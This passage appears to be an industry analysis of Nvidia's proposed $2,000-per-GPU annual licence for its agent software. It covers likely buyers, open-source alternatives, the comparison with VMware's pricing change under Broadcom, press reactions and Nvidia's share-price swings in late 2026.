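The largest cloud companies have the least reason to buy the software for their own use. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year in salary, benefits and equipment, the $200 million annual fee for 100,000 GPUs would pay for 400 engineers. These companies already employ teams that write serving and security software, and they would not want to depend on Nvidia for that software as well as for chips. They might still sell the licence to their customers, as Amazon already does with AI Enterprise in its marketplace.

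On the same assumption, the fee for 250 GPUs would pay for one engineer. One person could not replace everything in a package like AI Enterprise and also answer calls at night. A team of five might manage, and would cost as much as licences for 1,250 GPUs. The number of GPUs above which an in-house team costs less than the fee depends on what the fee covers, but companies with a few hundred GPUs are more likely to buy than companies with tens of thousands.

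Smaller cloud providers often have thousands of GPUs but fewer engineers than Amazon or Google. Sweezy (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Disrupts Tech Supply Chain With New GPU Revenue Sharing Model* that Nvidia also began offering some of them credit support in return for a share of their revenue, and names Sharon AI and Firmus among the partners. A provider with such a deal already makes continuing payments to Nvidia for its GPUs, so a licence would be a second charge on the same income.

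A revenue share falls when a provider has few customers, but the licence fee would not. A provider with 10,000 GPUs would owe $20 million a year even if half of them had no one renting them. If it passed the fee on to customers, a competitor that used free software could undercut it by 23 to 38 cents an hour. Nvidia might find it simpler to include the software in the revenue-sharing deal, and a provider that relies on Nvidia's credit would find it hard to refuse.

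Ordinary businesses that run their own GPUs are the most plausible buyers. 黑白 (2026), in *黄仁勋：买完我们的显卡还要给英伟达打授权费* ("Jensen Huang: after buying our graphics cards, you still have to pay Nvidia a licence fee"), argued that they will accept the fee because a package from Nvidia would save them much of the work of assembling the other things they need to deploy agents: somewhere to run them, a way to isolate them, control over permissions, and management tools.

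The argument is sensible, though 黑白 did not quote a business that agreed with it. It applies best to a company like the one with the accounts agent, which wants its invoices checked without having to become an expert on sandboxes. It applies less well if the company buys its agent from an accounting software firm, because that firm would choose the serving software and the company might never know whether its subscription included a payment to Nvidia.

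Universities and research institutes can already buy the whole AI Enterprise suite for $1,125 per GPU per year. A $2,000 fee without an academic discount would cost them 78% more, possibly for less software. With the usual 75% discount, the fee would be $500. Many research computing centers have staff who are used to running open-source software, and their budgets often make it easier to buy equipment once than to pay for a subscription every year. Government agencies that don't qualify for academic prices are in a position closer to that of ordinary businesses. Some would value a supplier that promises security fixes, particularly if their rules forbid software that lacks such a supplier.

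### What buyers could use instead

A customer can keep using its Nvidia GPUs without paying the fee, because open-source programs that run on them can do most of what Nvidia's software does. Switching to other chips would be a much bigger change.

| Purpose | Alternative | Licence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving models | vLLM or SGLang | Apache 2.0 | The customer has to arrange its own support |
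| Isolating agents | gVisor, from Google, or Firecracker, from Amazon | Apache 2.0 | General sandboxes without OpenShell's detailed policies for agents |
| Running AI on AMD's GPUs | ROCm | Mostly MIT and other open-source licences | Some programs written for CUDA need changes |
| Running AI on Google's TPUs | JAX and XLA | Apache 2.0 | Customers mostly have to rent the chips from Google |
| Running AI on Amazon's Trainium chips | Neuron | Partly open source, with no separate charge | Customers mostly have to rent the chips from Amazon |

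vLLM is the most direct substitute for the serving software in Nvidia's paid suite. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and now works with Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips. A company that uses it can change its hardware later with less rewriting. Red Hat sells a supported version, so a bank that insists on a support contract does not have to get one from Nvidia.

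Customers could also avoid the fee by combining Dynamo and OpenShell, which Nvidia offers for free, but they would not get Nvidia's support. Sentry is the hardest part of the design to replace, since other companies' monitoring products may not be able to watch an agent from separate hardware as Sentry does.

The driver and CUDA, which have no real substitute on Nvidia's GPUs, are free, but Nvidia controls their terms. In late 2017, it changed the licence for its GeForce drivers to forbid most uses in data centers, which pushed some customers toward its more expensive cards. Nvidia could similarly attach a fee to its data center drivers, and then even Amazon could avoid it only by buying fewer Nvidia chips. Huang did not suggest doing this. It would also anger Nvidia's biggest customers, who have the most money to spend on chips of their own.

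Some leading AI developers have shown that they can do much of their work without Nvidia. By Lockwood's count in March 2026, none of the three highest-ranked models relied only on Nvidia's technology, and only four of the top ten did. Anthropic had built its models largely with chips from Google and Amazon. Lockwood thinks Anthropic turned to Nvidia only because Google and Amazon could not add capacity fast enough.

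Few other buyers have that freedom. Lockwood also considers Nvidia years ahead of its competitors in chips for the wider market and in the software around them, and says a growing number of companies rely on Nvidia to work out how their programs should run. The fee alone would rarely justify such a company leaving. Five years of licences for a 72-GPU rack would cost $720,000, while three engineers at $500,000 each would cost $1.5 million for one year of moving and testing the company's programs. The same licences for 100,000 GPUs would cost $1 billion, enough to fund a serious effort to switch.

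### The comparison with VMware

VMware is the best-known recent case of a data center software supplier changing how it charges. Its main product lets one server run many virtual machines. Broadcom bought the company in November 2023, and the next month it stopped selling perpetual licences and moved customers to subscriptions for larger bundles. AT&T sued in 2024 and said Broadcom had proposed raising AT&T's costs by 1,050%. They settled later that year.

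A fee on installed GPUs would fall on customers who had already bought the machines and built their systems around them. Like VMware's customers, many would find it cheaper to pay than to leave. VMware customers' bills also depended on the bundle and on how Broadcom counted processor cores. The number of licences Nvidia requires for a two-die module could affect its customers' bills just as much.

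The comparison with Broadcom is otherwise poor. Broadcom stopped offering a type of licence its customers relied on. Nvidia has so far withdrawn nothing, and it cannot take back the open-source versions of OpenShell and Dynamo. Broadcom also had little to lose from most of the businesses that used VMware, because they bought few of its other products. Nvidia hopes to sell its customers another generation of GPUs within a few years, so a price increase on VMware's scale would put far more of its revenue at risk than it could bring in.

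### What customers, analysts and journalists said

No named customer, financial analyst or industry analyst appears to have commented publicly on the fee by early December 2026. Some analysts may have discussed it in client notes, which they don't usually publish. Customers negotiating with Nvidia would have had good reasons to keep quiet.

Several companies have publicly supported Nvidia's agent software, but that is not evidence that they would pay the $2,000 fee. In its report on the fee, HardverFokusz.hu said that Anthropic and Salesforce had joined as partners, Anthropic with its Claude agents and Salesforce with a tool for administrators that works through Slack. Both can gain customers by making their agents work with OpenShell, regardless of who pays for the licence.

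Lockwood gives an example of how little such support can mean. In September 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for handling very long inputs, and named Cursor, Runway and Magic as launch partners. Six months later, Nvidia did not mention the chip at its main conference. Lockwood concluded that Nvidia had dropped it, and joked that the partners had perhaps backed it because Nvidia asked them to.

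The nearest thing to an outside analysis of the fee was FourWeekMBA's scenario, which assumed demand for five million licences.

Trade journalists were the only group to respond in any number, and most of them focused on how much Nvidia could earn. Lockwood's account of the March conference may help explain why. He argued that Huang speaks to two audiences, engineers and investors, and found that Huang mentioned "tokens" in the keynote mainly when talking about money. A forecast that licensing will become a major part of the business would also interest investors more than engineers.

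The journalists differed more in tone than in substance. 葉 took the fee as a sign that Nvidia was shifting its focus from selling hardware to licensing software. PCWPlus.hu complained in its headline that the chips were already very expensive, then conceded that the hypothetical sums were hard to dispute. Le Comptoir du Hardware was more sarcastic, writing in its headline that Huang saw the future through rose-tinted glasses, then changing the color to green in the line below, for Nvidia's logo and banknotes.

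黑白, on the Chinese gaming site 3DM, was unusual in considering how different buyers might react. It reported that the fee had worried consumers, who had seen Adobe switch from selling its programs outright to charging subscriptions. Like the claim about businesses, this one had no quotations to support it. The article also included a remark by Huang that people might one day stop classifying Nvidia as a chip company, which would be unlikely to reassure someone who only wanted a graphics card.

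The fee as Huang described it is unlikely to affect gamers, because it covers agent software in AI factories. 黑白 told them not to worry too much, and said they could buy cards from AMD if Nvidia ever did charge them extra for software. Gamers would object strongly to a fee of $2,000 a year because it would be most of the price of an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, which Le Comptoir du Hardware listed from about €2,423 on 26 October. For a GPU in a Blackwell rack, the annual fee would be about 5% of the price.

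Reader comments reveal almost nothing about how customers responded. TechSpot's article, on a site for technology enthusiasts, drew eight comments, and 3DM's reprint of 黑白's article initially drew none. Even hundreds of angry comments would mainly reflect the views of people who buy a card or two for themselves, since managers who buy licences for thousands of GPUs are unlikely to discuss their decisions there.

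### Why the share price reveals little

It is hard to tell from Nvidia's share price whether investors expected the fee to bring in a lot of money. The shares moved so much that autumn, for reasons unrelated to software licences, that any rise caused by Huang's mention of the fee would be very hard to find.

Nvidia's shares were probably already falling when Huang spoke. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia faces $470 billion two-day wipeout, $1.7 trillion in market cap erased* reported that they fell 32% over 24 trading days, starting before the scandal over Huang's private life. If that period ended when Huang resigned on 12 November, it began around 12 October, ten days before his remark.

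Bigger news then moved Nvidia's shares. AI shares fell sharply on 5 November because investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction, according to Rahman's *Nvidia spy drama sparks second stock market shock in a week* (2026). Nvidia partly recovered the next day, but fell more than 6% in early trading on 9 November after its board said it would investigate reports that Huang had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. The shares fell another 13% when Huang resigned three days later, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026).

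Huang's reinstatement on 23 November added almost $1 trillion to Nvidia's value in a day. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Nvidia Stock Has Now Fallen Far Below When Jensen Huang Was First* that two days later the shares fell by more than 8% to around $142, below their price when Huang left. David Morrison, an analyst at the broker Trade Nation, said some investors had used the jump to reduce their AI holdings. He thought that relying so heavily on one person "reeks of desperation."

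Licensing doesn't seem to have been a major concern for investors. 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026) ("Nvidia's earnings call"), a report on the November results, listed turmoil in Nvidia's leadership, new American export rules and pressure on profit margins as the main uncertainties. Each could affect far more revenue than the fee.

A careful test would compare Nvidia's shares with those of other chip companies on 22 October, and again on Monday 26 October after the story had spread, to remove some of the general movement in AI stocks. The test would still be weak, because investors knew too little about the fee to estimate the income from it.

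The fee's possible effect on Nvidia's market value is also small compared with the other movements. If investors had expected all five million licences to sell and valued the $10 billion a year at ten times revenue, Nvidia would have gained $100 billion in value. That is an eighth of the roughly $800 billion it lost in the week Huang resigned.
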